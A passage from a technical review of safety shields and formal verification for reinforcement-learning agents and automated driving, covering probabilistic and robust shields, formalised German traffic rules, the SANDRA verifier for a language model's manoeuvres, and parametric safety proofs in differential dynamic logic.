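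By the rule of three, the same hundred crash-free runs put the crash probability below about 3% with 95% confidence. A shield that used 0.97 instead of 1 as the probability of safety would therefore rely on a bound that is wrong at most 5% of the time. The critic's output has no such known error rate.

A neural critic adds errors of its own, because updating its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. In the table version, the online step size on the Stochastic Map was 1, so each new target replaced the old estimate, and one lucky step could erase what earlier steps had shown. Ascari and colleagues claim that the critic is accurate and support this with coloured maps of its estimates, in which the dangerous areas clearly stand out. These maps can show that the critic ranks the options sensibly, but not that an option with an estimated safety of 0.999 is really that safe.

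The shield only makes dangerous actions less likely, and the risks of successive actions add up over a journey, so even a perfect critic wouldn't limit the total risk.

### Keeping a limit when the probabilities are known

Heck and colleagues build shields that keep the risk of a whole journey within a fixed limit. A small example shows why, as they proved in the result mentioned earlier, no shield can always do this and also leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Suppose traffic sends the car to junction A or junction B with equal probability. At each junction, one action is safe and the other always causes a crash. The permitted risk is 0.5, which is far too high for a real car but keeps the arithmetic simple.

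A policy that takes the dangerous action at only one of the two junctions, A or B, has a risk of exactly 0.5, which is acceptable. A policy that takes it at both always crashes. When the car arrives at A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at B. If the shield permits the dangerous action at both junctions, it lets the second policy exceed the limit, and if it blocks the action at either one, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

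The solution is to decide in advance where to allow risk, for example at A only. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it keeps the limit and permitting any further policy would break it. They build toward such a shield step by step, starting with one that permits only the lowest-risk actions and then going through the agent's recorded decisions. They add a decision only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows would still keep the limit.

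This also works while the agent is running, as long as the shield changes only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could permit the dangerous action at whichever of A or B the agent reached, and the risk would be 1 again.

In a model of drone deliveries, a reward-seeking agent without a shield had a risk of 0.24, above the limit of 0.2. A classical shield that tolerates no risk permitted 21% of the agent's choices, while the shield built from recorded decisions permitted 66% and kept the risk at 0.200. In a power-management task with a risk limit of 0.01, one of the older filters that judge a single action at a time left the agent with a risk of 0.479.

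The guarantee requires a complete Markov decision process, including the probability of every transition. The largest model tested had 87,000 states, and none of the tests involved road traffic. For a car, someone would have to supply the probability of everything another driver might do.

### Keeping a limit when the probabilities come from samples

Nobody knows those probabilities exactly, and shields that treat estimates as exact can fail. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a range and assumes the worst value in it. The result is a robust Markov decision process, in effect a game in which the agent chooses the action and an adversary chooses the probabilities.

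The shield tracks a violation budget, which is the risk that the agent may still take. At each step, the agent allocates a budget to every possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least an upper bound on the risk that remains there if the agent behaves as safely as it can. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities of reaching each state within the given ranges, must not exceed the current budget.

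Suppose the car has a budget of 0.02 and is considering an action that leads either to a clear road, which needs at least 0.005, or to a tight merge, which needs at least 0.1. If the probability of the merge is at most 0.1, the worst case needs

$$0.9\times0.005+0.1\times0.1=0.0145,$$

and the car may take the action. If there are only enough data to say that the probability is at most 0.2, the worst case needs 0.024, so the car can't take the action with certainty.

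Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield stays within the limit for all probabilities in the ranges. The limit therefore also holds in the real system if the true probabilities lie in those ranges. They also prove that, under further conditions, the agent loses little or no reward by using the shield, compared with the best policy that stays within the limit.

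The ranges come from a standard statistical formula, the Clopper-Pearson interval. If an event never occurs in $n$ trials, and the interval may miss the true value with probability $\tau$, its upper end is

$$1-(\tau/2)^{1/n}.$$

For a hundred trials and $\tau=0.05$, the upper end of the interval is 3.6%, whereas a critic's estimate would be close to zero. A shield depends on many intervals all being right. To be 95% confident in a thousand intervals together, the designer has to set $\tau$ to 0.00005 for each, which raises the upper end to 10% for the same hundred trials.

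The team tested the method on media streaming and two grid games, including Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the limit. Where the researchers could build one, the agent met its safety threshold and earned more reward as the number of samples increased. Shields built on single best estimates often missed the threshold at small and medium sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, far too few to confirm that the risk is small, so the evidence for the robust shield's safety is the proof rather than the experiments.

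That proof requires a finite set of states that covers everything relevant to safety. It also assumes correct grounding, meaning that the shield has the car's true state, whereas Yang and colleagues had tried to handle uncertain facts. Samples alone can't show that an event is impossible, so the designers must know in advance either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for any that can.

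The samples must also include dangerous actions. Developers can't safely make a real car cut in front of a lorry thousands of times to narrow a confidence interval, so most of these samples would come from a simulator. The 95% confidence would then apply only to the simulated traffic.

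## Verified action sets for formalised traffic rules

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich permit an action only if the car stays safe in response to anything other road users could do, however unlikely. Unlike a probabilistic shield, their method doesn't need measurements of how often other drivers do dangerous things. They have also translated German traffic law into logical formulas, so their rules come from statutes and court decisions instead of recorded driving.

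### Checking everything that could happen

Before permitting an action, the verifier computes the reachable set, given bounds on sensor errors and on how hard vehicles can brake and accelerate. The exact set usually has a complicated shape, so the verifier encloses it in a slightly larger set with a simpler shape. This over-approximation can cause the verifier to reject a safe action, but not to accept an unsafe one, as long as the bounds hold.

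Krasowski and colleagues do the check with a single inequality. They describe the permitted states by linear limits, $Cs\le q$, and the reachable set by its centre $c$ and a matrix $G$, in which each column stands for one source of uncertainty. The whole set is permitted if

$$Cc+|CG|\,\mathbf{1}\le q,$$

where $|CG|\,\mathbf{1}$ adds up the worst effect of every source. Suppose the predicted gap is 21 m, the radar may be wrong by 1 m, and the vehicle ahead may change its speed enough to alter the gap by another 1.5 m. The worst-case gap is 18.5 m. If the rule requires 18.83 m, the verifier rejects the action, although the likeliest outcome is fine.

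The action must also leave the car with a safe way to continue. For a simple machine, researchers can compute in advance a control-invariant set, a set of states that the machine can always stay within by choosing a suitable action. Traffic changes too much for that, so the car's software instead searches for a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a stop or following the vehicle ahead under a provably correct cruise controller.

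With such a plan, the induction argument described earlier applies because the car starts with a verified action, and each verified action leads only to states where another is available.

The car also keeps its last verified fail-safe plan and carries it out if the verifier finds no new one or runs out of time. This ensures that at least one permitted action always exists, which a mask built directly from a learned formula can't do.

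The first half of the argument can fail because the car has no verified action to start with, for example if a driver switches the system on 5 m behind a lorry at full speed. The second half can fail if another vehicle behaves outside the assumed bounds, since a verified action can then lead to a state that the verification did not cover. Krasowski and colleagues add that the car's perception needs verification too, because the proof assumes the measured state is correct within a known error.

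### What legal safety leaves out

No system could guarantee that an action is safe against everything other drivers might do. A car waiting at a red light, for example, can't prevent a lorry from driving into it from behind. Designers therefore often settle for legal safety, which doesn't count unavoidable violations caused by others. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) defines a car as legally safe if it cannot cause any violation of the traffic rules.

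In practice, the verifier assumes that other road users obey certain rules and leaves illegal behaviour out of its predictions. For example, it might assume that oncoming vehicles stay on their own side of the road. Without that assumption, a car could hardly use a two-way country road. Some systems drop the assumption for a particular vehicle once they detect it breaking a rule, but by then it may be too late to avoid a collision.

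A legally safe car can still crash, and the proof does not bound how often. The crash rate depends on how often other drivers break the rules and how much room the car has left itself when they do.

### A benchmark of replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of hard shield on two control tasks, neither of which involves driving. The agent balances an inverted pendulum in one task and holds a simulated drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances in the other. They tested five training algorithms with ten random seeds each, and computed one control-invariant set per task so that all three shields used the same safety information.

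The unshielded agents violated the limits in training, even after their behaviour had settled, while the shielded agents never did. For the drone, the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set assumed in the verification, so the theorem predicts zero violations. The result confirms that the software works, but it doesn't test whether anyone can find the right bounds for a real machine.

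Replacement, which swaps each unsafe action for a random safe one, achieved a higher reward on the drone task than projection or masking, averaged over the five algorithms. It also intervened less often than projection. Penalising the agent each time the shield intervened improved training further. With that penalty, replacement and projection both outperformed the average unshielded agent.

Projection moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, which tends to leave the agent with few safe actions at the next step. Several unsafe proposals in a row can leave it with almost none. Small rounding errors can also leave the projection without a solution, so it needs a fallback even though a solution always exists in theory.

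The result for masking is less informative. No method existed for masking continuous actions, so the researchers devised a simple one that works only if the safe actions form a box centred in the full range of actions. When the safe set had another shape, the mask excluded some safe actions. This problem does not arise when the actions are a short list of manoeuvres, and Krasowski and colleagues describe masking as easy to implement and effective in that case. A car choosing between keeping and changing lanes is closer to that case than to the drone.

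### German motorway law in temporal logic

A verifier needs a precise rule, but traffic law is often deliberately vague. German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, but doesn't give a formula for that distance. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) sets out nine motorway rules in a form that a computer can check.

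They collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, and restated each rule in precise German or English so that lawyers could check it. They then defined the facts that the rule refers to, such as "in the same lane", and combined them into a formula. They used metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always". The rule about distance is

$$\begin{aligned}
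G\big(&\text{same lane}\wedge\text{other vehicle in front}\\
&\wedge\neg O_{[0,3]}(\text{cut-in}\wedge P\,\neg\text{cut-in})\ \rightarrow\ \text{safe distance}\big).
\end{aligned}$$

$P$ refers to the previous moment, so "cut-in $\wedge\,P\,\neg$cut-in" is true at the moment another vehicle starts to cut in. $O_{[0,3]}$ means "at some point in the last three seconds". The formula therefore requires a safe distance to every vehicle ahead in the same lane, but allows three seconds to restore it after a vehicle cuts in.

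The learned motorway rules have no such exception, and their minimum speed is missing one too. Maierhofer and colleagues formalise the duty not to obstruct traffic as driving less than 15 m/s below the appropriate speed, which they set at 36.66 m/s on a motorway without a limit. A car there has to travel faster than 21.66 m/s, which is close to the learned minimum of 20.67 m/s. But the legal version doesn't apply behind a slow vehicle, and without this exception the learned rule drives the car into a traffic jam. The minimum can be learned from recordings of free-flowing traffic, but they don't show when it stops applying.

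### How many drivers obeyed

Maierhofer and colleagues checked eight of the rules on more than 2,500 vehicles. Most of the vehicles came from highD, the drone recordings from which Baert and colleagues had learned their motorway rules. Each recording lasts only several seconds. The shares below are 100% minus the published compliance rates.

| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37.1% |
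| Obey the speed limits | 22.1% |
| Don't brake hard without reason | 5.1% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.8% |
| Don't obstruct traffic | 0.2% |
| Don't stop; don't turn or reverse; keep an emergency lane free | 0% |
| At least one of the above | 63.4% |

The zeros are uninformative, because the recordings contain no situation that would have tested those three rules.

The shares for the individual rules add up to 65.3%, only slightly more than the 63.4% of vehicles that broke at least one rule. Fewer than 2% of vehicles therefore broke more than one, so most drivers who followed too closely were not speeding.

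The test of following distance was also lenient. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s², which suits a fast-reacting automated vehicle with excellent tyres. Under these assumptions, two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) need only about 11 m between them. With a reaction time of one second, they would need 32 m, and more drivers would have failed.

Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, counted violations in highD by time step instead of by vehicle. Drivers were too close in 11.47% of time steps and too fast in 36.65%. Tailgating therefore involves many drivers for part of the time. A rule learner trained on individual time steps would have a smaller share of distance-rule violations in its data than one trained on whole journeys labelled lawful or unlawful.

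Gressenbuch and Althoff found unnecessary braking in only 0.02% of time steps, but they had changed that rule first. The 2020 version compares the car's acceleration with that of the vehicle ahead and allows a difference of 2 m/s². If the vehicle ahead speeds up at 2 m/s² while the car slows very gently, at 0.5 m/s², the difference is 2.5 m/s² and the car's braking counts as abrupt. This mistake shows that lawyers and engineers can also get a rule wrong, but Gressenbuch and Althoff could see and correct it because the rule was written down.

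Violation rates this high are a serious problem for learning rules from such recordings. In the navigation experiment by Baert and colleagues, the learned region became unreliable once 20% to 30% of demonstrators broke the rule. On the motorway, 37% broke the distance rule. The two settings differ too much to apply the same threshold directly, but there is little reason to expect a learner to recover a lawful minimum gap from this data.

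Removing drivers who break a traffic rule from the data would help, but a developer needs the formal rule to identify them. Once the developer has that rule, learning an approximation of it from the remaining drivers adds little. Learning is more useful for habits that no law specifies, such as how much room to leave when merging, and the developer can use the formalised traffic rules to screen those demonstrations.

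### The legal gap and the learned gap

Let the car travel at speed $v$ and the vehicle ahead at $v_p$. If they can brake at $b$ and $b_p$, and the car takes $t_d$ seconds to react, the safe distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_p^2}{2b_p}+v\,t_d.$$

The first two terms are the braking distances of the car and of the vehicle ahead, and the last is how far the car travels before it reacts. The gap has to cover the extra distance the car needs to stop compared with the vehicle ahead. Comparing the two stopping points is enough as long as the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car. Otherwise, the vehicles could collide while braking even if their calculated stopping points are far enough apart.

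Take a car at 36 m/s (130 km/h) behind another at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If both can brake at 8 m/s² and the car reacts in half a second, it needs

$$\frac{36^2}{16}-\frac{30^2}{16}+36\times0.5=81-56.25+18=42.75\text{ m}.$$

The rule learned from highD allows a following distance of 18.83 m. If the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can at that distance, the following car hits it after about two seconds, while travelling 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster than the vehicle ahead.

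The safe distance depends on the assumed reaction time and braking values. With the values that Maierhofer and colleagues used, it is 32.7 m, still far more than the learned gap. Someone has to choose these values, unless the proof leaves them unspecified and they are learned later.

The learned gap isn't always too short. With the original assumptions of 8 m/s² and half a second, the formula gives the following distances:

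| Car's speed | Speed of vehicle ahead | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 12.5 m |
| 36 m/s | 36 m/s | 18 m |
| 36 m/s | 30 m/s | 42.75 m |
| 25 m/s | 5 m/s | 50 m |

A fixed gap of 18.83 m is adequate whenever the two speeds match, and needlessly long in slow traffic. It is much too short when the car is closing in on the one ahead, which is when the gap matters most. A fixed gap of 50 m would cover every row but would be far too long in a traffic jam, so the rule has to include both speeds.

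### Verifying a language model's manoeuvres

SANDRA applies the Munich approach to a large language model, such as GPT-4o, that can't be trusted to drive on its own. A program describes the traffic in words and prompts the model to rank its three best manoeuvres. Each combines a speed command (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a choice of lane. The program turns each manoeuvre into a temporal formula and adds the traffic rules. It then computes the set of states the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding every place where another vehicle might be. The car takes the highest-ranked manoeuvre for which this set never becomes empty. If all three fail, it switches to a fail-safe trajectory.

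In one scene, the car approached a junction in the German town of Göppingen at 7.7 m/s, with an instruction to drive faster. GPT-4o suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. The reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds, because by then every remaining state overlapped with the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. Keeping speed and moving right also failed, but slowing down in the same lane passed.

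SANDRA over-approximates the motion of its own car as well as that of the other cars. It treats its own car as a point that can accelerate in any direction within limits. An empty set therefore shows that the real car has no way through, so the program is right to reject the manoeuvre, but a non-empty set may contain only paths that the real car can't follow. Proof that the car can follow one requires a concrete trajectory, either from a planner that searches inside the set or from the fail-safe plan.

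Lin and colleagues tested SANDRA in a motorway simulation against DiLu, an earlier language-model driver with a memory of past experience. They ran SANDRA with a single likely forecast for each vehicle and with worst-case sets, each with and without traffic rules in the check. These are the results for the hardest of three traffic settings, from 30 runs of 30 steps (six seconds) each.

| Version | Runs without a collision | Steps at a safe distance | Steps without needless hard braking | Distance covered | Share of fail-safe steps |
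|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 12.1 | 14.7 | 94.8 m | – |
| Likely forecast | 73.3% | 17.5 | 19.5 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| Likely forecast and traffic rules | 96.7% | 27.2 | 26.3 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| Worst-case sets | 100% | 21.4 | 14.3 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| Worst-case sets and traffic rules | 100% | 27.7 | 23.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

In the two easier settings, DiLu finished 93.3% and 76.7% of runs without a collision, while both worst-case versions again finished all of them. Worst-case sets clearly help when the check contains no traffic rules. With a single forecast, the car collided in more than a quarter of runs in the hardest setting because other vehicles didn't behave as predicted.

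Even the strictest version broke the distance rule in about two of 30 steps and the braking rule in about six. All versions obeyed the speed limit throughout. The published number of steps that obey every rule is lower than the minimum these separate counts imply, particularly in the lightest traffic (20.8 steps, against a minimum of 23.7), so the compliance figures deserve some caution.

The perfect collision record doesn't demonstrate the proof either. Most runs began with the car already too close to the vehicle ahead, so the induction had no valid starting point for the distance rule. The simulator also had no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin and colleagues used a stronger version of its "slower" command in place of a verified fail-safe trajectory. As an ordinary test result, by the rule of three, 90 collision-free runs in three settings are consistent with a collision rate of up to 3.3% per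 six seconds of driving. This assumes independent runs, but the researchers used the same ten random seeds three times.

### Predicting violations beyond the planning horizon

Some violations become unavoidable several seconds before they happen. Suppose a car is overtaking a lorry at 25 m/s as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. A planner that plans two seconds ahead covers 50 m of road. If a lane change takes four seconds, the car needs 100 m to return to the right lane, so the violation is already certain when the sign first appears in the plan.

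*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned long-range estimate of rule compliance to such a planner. The planner still generates feasible trajectories and checks them for collisions. A neural network then estimates how well the car will obey the rule from each state onwards, and the planner gives priority to trajectories with high estimates. The network learns from the rule's robustness, the margin by which the car obeys or breaks the rule. For a speed limit, the robustness is the limit minus the car's speed.

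The researchers trained separate networks for keeping a safe distance, obeying no-overtaking signs and not driving faster than traffic on the left. They used 100 highD scenarios and added the signs by hand, since the recordings contain none. With a sign at 300 m, the ordinary planner's score began to fall at 250 m and the network's estimate at about 230 m. The network's estimate fell earlier in the left lane than near the right-hand one, which makes sense because a car further to the left needs more time to move over. But the ordinary planner could detect signs only from 50 m away, while the network received their positions from 100 m, so the extra 20 m of warning may come from the longer detection range rather than better prediction.

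Huang and colleagues claim that the method prevents violations, but their preprint contains no success or violation rates, only training curves and maps of the estimates. For the distance rule, the network came to predict about 90% of the variation in future reward. Accurate prediction does not establish compliance, however, and the average reward fell from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there. The estimates for the rule about traffic on the left remained unstable, which the researchers attribute to its dependence on interactions between many vehicles.

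A learned estimate of this kind could complement a verifier by steering the car away from situations in which only the fail-safe plan remains. The verifier would still determine which actions are permitted, so an error in the estimate would make the drive slower or less comfortable, but not less safe.

### Caution and computing time

The most common objection to worst-case reasoning is that it makes cars drive too cautiously. If the vehicle ahead travels at 25 m/s and could brake at 8 m/s², the nearest position it might occupy is 4 m behind its expected position after one second, 16 m after two and 36 m after three. This gap grows with the square of time, so the positions other vehicles might occupy soon cover most of the road. SANDRA uses worst-case sets for only 1.6 seconds ahead, compared with three seconds for single forecasts, and relies on the fail-safe plan beyond that.

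In the lightest traffic setting, the car with worst-case sets covered 113.6 m, almost as much as DiLu's 116.5 m. Adding the traffic rules cut the distance to 85.6 m and raised the share of fail-safe steps from 3.8% to 25.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the starting positions, since the car first had to brake hard to restore a legal gap. If they are right, a car that starts with a legal gap would lose less distance, but they didn't test this.

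Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs analysis, an older technique, can handle safe sets of almost any shape, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables and becomes impractical above about four. The set-based methods from Munich need simpler shapes, and for most of these the computing time grows only polynomially. SANDRA's safety check took 0.033 seconds on average.

The simulated car made a new decision every 0.2 seconds, but GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds per decision, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 139 m. A small local model took 0.67 seconds, which is still too slow. Checking all 12 combinations of speed and lane took less time than asking a language model for three. A designer could therefore verify all 12 first and let any policy network choose from those that pass, which is ordinary action masking with a verified safety function.

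### When lawful rules conflict

In the Göppingen scene, slowing down passed the collision check but failed when the check also included the traffic rules. The car was going too fast to restore a safe distance gently, and braking hard would have broken the rule against unnecessary braking. No manoeuvre satisfied both requirements, so the car followed its fail-safe plan and stopped.

The formulas make this kind of conflict likely. The 2020 version allows hard braking once the safe distance has been lost, but not to preserve it. Lin and colleagues instead treat braking as justified whenever the car is executing a fail-safe plan. The car then formally complies with the rule, but the system's own emergency mode determines what counts as an emergency.

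Huang and colleagues rank safe distance first, no-overtaking signs second and traffic on the left last. A person can defend that order by pointing to the harm each rule prevents. But the team trained the three networks separately and proposes to combine their estimates in a weighted sum, which isn't a strict ranking because a large enough gain on a minor rule can outweigh a small loss on the most important one. Their experiments contain no case in which two of the rules conflict.

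### Drivers outside the model

The proof covers only what the model covers, and the models remain narrow. A guarantee would be most valuable at junctions, but its assumptions are hardest to meet there. Mistakes about priority caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, and another 18.9% happened while somebody was turning, reversing or joining traffic, according to *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022). The paper extends the formulas to junctions but leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and police officers directing traffic, and it assumes that the car has a clear view of the whole junction.

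Predicting illegal behaviour could fill part of the gap. Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks to forecast, up to four seconds ahead, which vehicles would break a rule. Speeding was easy to predict because it tends to continue. Forecasts of unsafe distance got worse with time, and the networks failed to predict unnecessary braking more than about two seconds ahead. Sudden braking without a visible cause is one of the behaviours a following car most needs to anticipate, but the data contain little that helps predict it.

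A car can be proved legally safe and still be hit from behind, because legal safety doesn't count the following drivers' mistakes against it. With worst-case sets and no traffic rules, SANDRA braked needlessly hard in roughly half of all steps. The other vehicles in that simulation follow a standard car-following model, which adjusts speed to the vehicle in front, so the test is weak evidence of how people would cope. On a real motorway, where more than a third of drivers keep too little distance even by the most generous standard, a car that relies on emergency braking will be hit from behind more often.

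## Safety proofs whose parameters are learned later

The safe distance behind another vehicle depends on how hard the car can brake, and the designer usually has to choose that number in advance. A cautious value makes the car leave long gaps even when the road is dry and the brakes are good. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which people write the rule with symbols in place of the uncertain numbers and prove it for every value within stated limits. While the agent runs, measurements narrow the range of values each symbol could take, and the shield permits more actions.

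A car travelling at speed $v$ with a guaranteed deceleration of $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), this distance is 50 m if the guaranteed deceleration is 4 m/s². If data raise the guarantee to 6 m/s², the distance falls to 33.3 m.

### A proof about every permitted choice

The proofs use differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. A typical safety claim has the form

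$$\text{Init}\rightarrow[(\text{Ctrl};\,\text{Plant})^*]\,\text{Safe}.$$

Init describes the allowed starting states. Ctrl is the program that sets the acceleration, and Plant contains the differential equations for the motion until the next decision. The star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that a car that starts in an allowed state stays safe however long it drives.

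"Every possible run" matters because the controller is nondeterministic, meaning that it lists the permitted actions without choosing one. In the paper's first example, a train at position $x$ must stop before a point $e$. It may always brake at $B$, and it may accelerate at $A$ only if

$$x+vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e,$$

where $T$ is the longest time until the next decision. The left-hand side is where the train would stop if it accelerated for the whole of that time and then braked. One proof covers any policy that chooses from this list, including a neural network that nobody understands.

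The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and still holds after every round of deciding and moving. Here the invariant is $x+v^2/2B\le e$, which means the train can still stop in time. People carry out the proof in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover. A tool called ModelPlex can extract the controller's test as a program, the shield, which checks proposed actions. If an action fails the test, a fallback such as full braking replaces it.

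A car approaching a stationary lorry can use the same test. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s, 70 m from the lorry, and the network proposes accelerating at 3 m/s² for one second. With guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², the car would need 87.6 m to accelerate and then stop, so the shield makes it brake instead. With 6 m/s², it would need 65.6 m, so the shield allows the acceleration. The proof already covers the motion that follows, so the shield only has to evaluate an inequality, whereas some verifiers compute reachable sets as the car drives.

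### Leaving the brakes unknown

The proof holds for any positive $B$, but the shield still needs a value that is true of the real vehicle. In the second example, the actual acceleration is $\theta u+\varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. Worn brakes would lower $\theta$, and a downhill slope would raise $\varphi$. If $\underline\theta$ is a lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar\varphi$ an upper bound on $\varphi$, full braking guarantees a deceleration of

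$$\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi.$$

With $B=8$, bounds of 0.6 and 0.8 guarantee 4 m/s². If measurements improve the bounds to 0.8 and 0.4, the guarantee rises to 6 m/s². The designers have to prove that tighter bounds can never turn a permitted state into a forbidden one. Otherwise, tightening a bound could leave the vehicle in a state with no safe way out. They must also prove that the controller always has at least one permitted action.

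An unknown can also be a whole function. In the third example, a slope adds $f(x)$ to the train's acceleration. The designers know only that $f$ never exceeds $F$ and changes by at most $k$ per metre. Take $B=4$, $F=3$ and $k=0.0025$, the values in one of the experiments. Without measurements, the train can count on a deceleration of only 1 m/s², so stopping from 30 m/s takes 450 m. Now suppose that measurements show the slope adds at most 1 m/s² at the current position. Over the next 450 m, this can grow to at most

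$$1+0.0025\times450=2.125,$$

which leaves a guaranteed deceleration of 1.875 m/s² and a stopping distance of 240 m.

### Measurements and the safety budget

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound might be wrong. Feng and colleagues handle this with a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer will accept. Each statistical update uses up part of this budget.

Suppose the car measures its own full braking, the sensor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.5$ m/s², and an update may be wrong with probability $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. From $n$ equally weighted readings with average $\bar m$, the lower bound is

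$$\bar m-\frac{z_\varepsilon\,\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad z_\varepsilon\approx4.75.$$

A single reading of 6.5 gives a bound of 4.1, while 23 readings that average 6.5 give a bound of 6.0. Setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ for the update would raise $z_\varepsilon$ to 5.61, so making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller widens the margin by only 18%.

When the unknown varies along the track, older readings are less useful because the slope may have changed since. The system then has to weigh averaging many readings against using only the nearest ones, and decide when to update and how much of its budget to use. An inference policy makes these choices. It can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning alongside the driving policy.

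The inference policy may use information about which readings exist and where the vehicle took them, but never their values. Otherwise, it could take many measurements and keep the most favorable ones. The system also never reuses a reading for a later decision, because earlier readings may have influenced where the vehicle went next. If the policy requests more budget than remains, the system skips the update.

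The main theorem states that an agent with a total budget of $\varepsilon$ stays safe for the entire run with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds for a run of any length, because the only accepted source of failure is a wrong bound, and the budget limits the combined risk of all updates. Once the budget is used up, the vehicle keeps its latest bounds and the guarantee still holds. If each journey gets a new budget, however, the risks add up. With a budget of $10^{-7}$ per journey, the guaranteed limit on the probability of any failure in 10,000 journeys is $10^{-3}$.

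### How a wrong bound voids the guarantee

Suppose the shield believes in 6 m/s², but the car can manage only 4. The shield lets it come within 33.3 m of the lorry at 20 m/s before it has to brake. The car then hits the lorry at

$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times4\times33.3}\approx11.5\text{ m/s},$$

or about 42 km/h. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its premises is false.

The budget covers such errors only if they come from the noise the designers described. If the sensor's true standard deviation is 1.0 instead of 0.5, the chance that the bound is wrong rises from one in a million to about one in 115. A sensor that always reads 1 m/s² too high is worse, because more readings narrow the estimate around the wrong value.

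The linear model of the brakes is also doubtful for cars. It lets the system infer the effect of full braking from gentle braking, but on a wet road a car may respond to gentle braking exactly as commanded and still skid under hard braking. Rain that starts mid-journey creates a further problem, because the method can tighten its bounds but not loosen them. The designers could include changing grip in the model, but only if they anticipated it.

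### Trains, a river and an aircraft

Feng and colleagues tested the method in four simulated case studies, one of them in two versions. They compared it with an agent that had no shield and with one whose shield kept its initial, cautious bounds. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

| Case study | No shield: return | No shield: crashes in training | Fixed shield: return | Adaptive shield: return |
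|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 110.7 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train, varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 102.7 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 94.3 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 325.7 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.7 | 987.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing. The unshielded agents still crashed after training in four of the five settings. Adaptation recovered much of the reward that the fixed shield gave up, though the unshielded trains still earned more. (On the varied tracks, the reward also includes a bonus for having some budget left, so it doesn't purely measure how well the train drives.)

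The benefit is clearest in the river example, where a robot has to find a bridge at night with a lamp that works only at close range. The fixed shield is never updated with the bridge's location, so the robot stays on its side of the river and is penalized 0.1 for each of 50 steps. With the adaptive shield, the robot learns to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it finds the bridge.

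On the train tracks, the best schedule for updating the bounds depended on the sensor. With a precise sensor, updating at every step earned 9.6 and updating every 20 steps earned 8.5. With a noisy sensor, updating at every step earned 6.4 and updating every 20 steps earned 8.7. The learned inference policy earned 9.1 with either sensor. The paper describes this as matching the best fixed schedule, which is slightly generous for the precise sensor, where the learned policy earned 0.5 less.

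The simulated environments fit the assumptions of the proof, so zero crashes were expected. A more informative test raised the budget for the train with the noisy sensor to 0.1 per episode, and the train crashed 124 times in training. Training ran for 400,000 steps, with at most 100 per episode, so there were at least 4,000 episodes, and the theorem allows at least 400 crashes on average. The designer therefore has to choose a budget that permits only an acceptable rate of crashes.

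The aircraft study comes closest to the problem of other drivers. The agent must treat the other aircraft as hostile unless evidence shows that it follows the avoidance rules. Each of the two sources of evidence wrongly clears a hostile aircraft with probability $10^{-4}$. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability $10^{-8}$, which is within the risk budget of $10^{-7}$. If they fail for the same reason, the risk could be $10^{-4}$, a thousand times the budget. Driving is harder still because a driver who has obeyed the rules so far may stop obeying them.

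### The same logic on a motorway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies differential dynamic logic to a controlled car that shares a single lane with one other car. The other car may accelerate or brake in any way within physical limits. The controlled car must be able to stop behind it even if the other car brakes as hard as possible and the controlled car brakes only at its guaranteed minimum. The proof keeps braking power, reaction time and top speed as symbols and covers driving of any duration. It excludes starting states in which a crash is already unavoidable.

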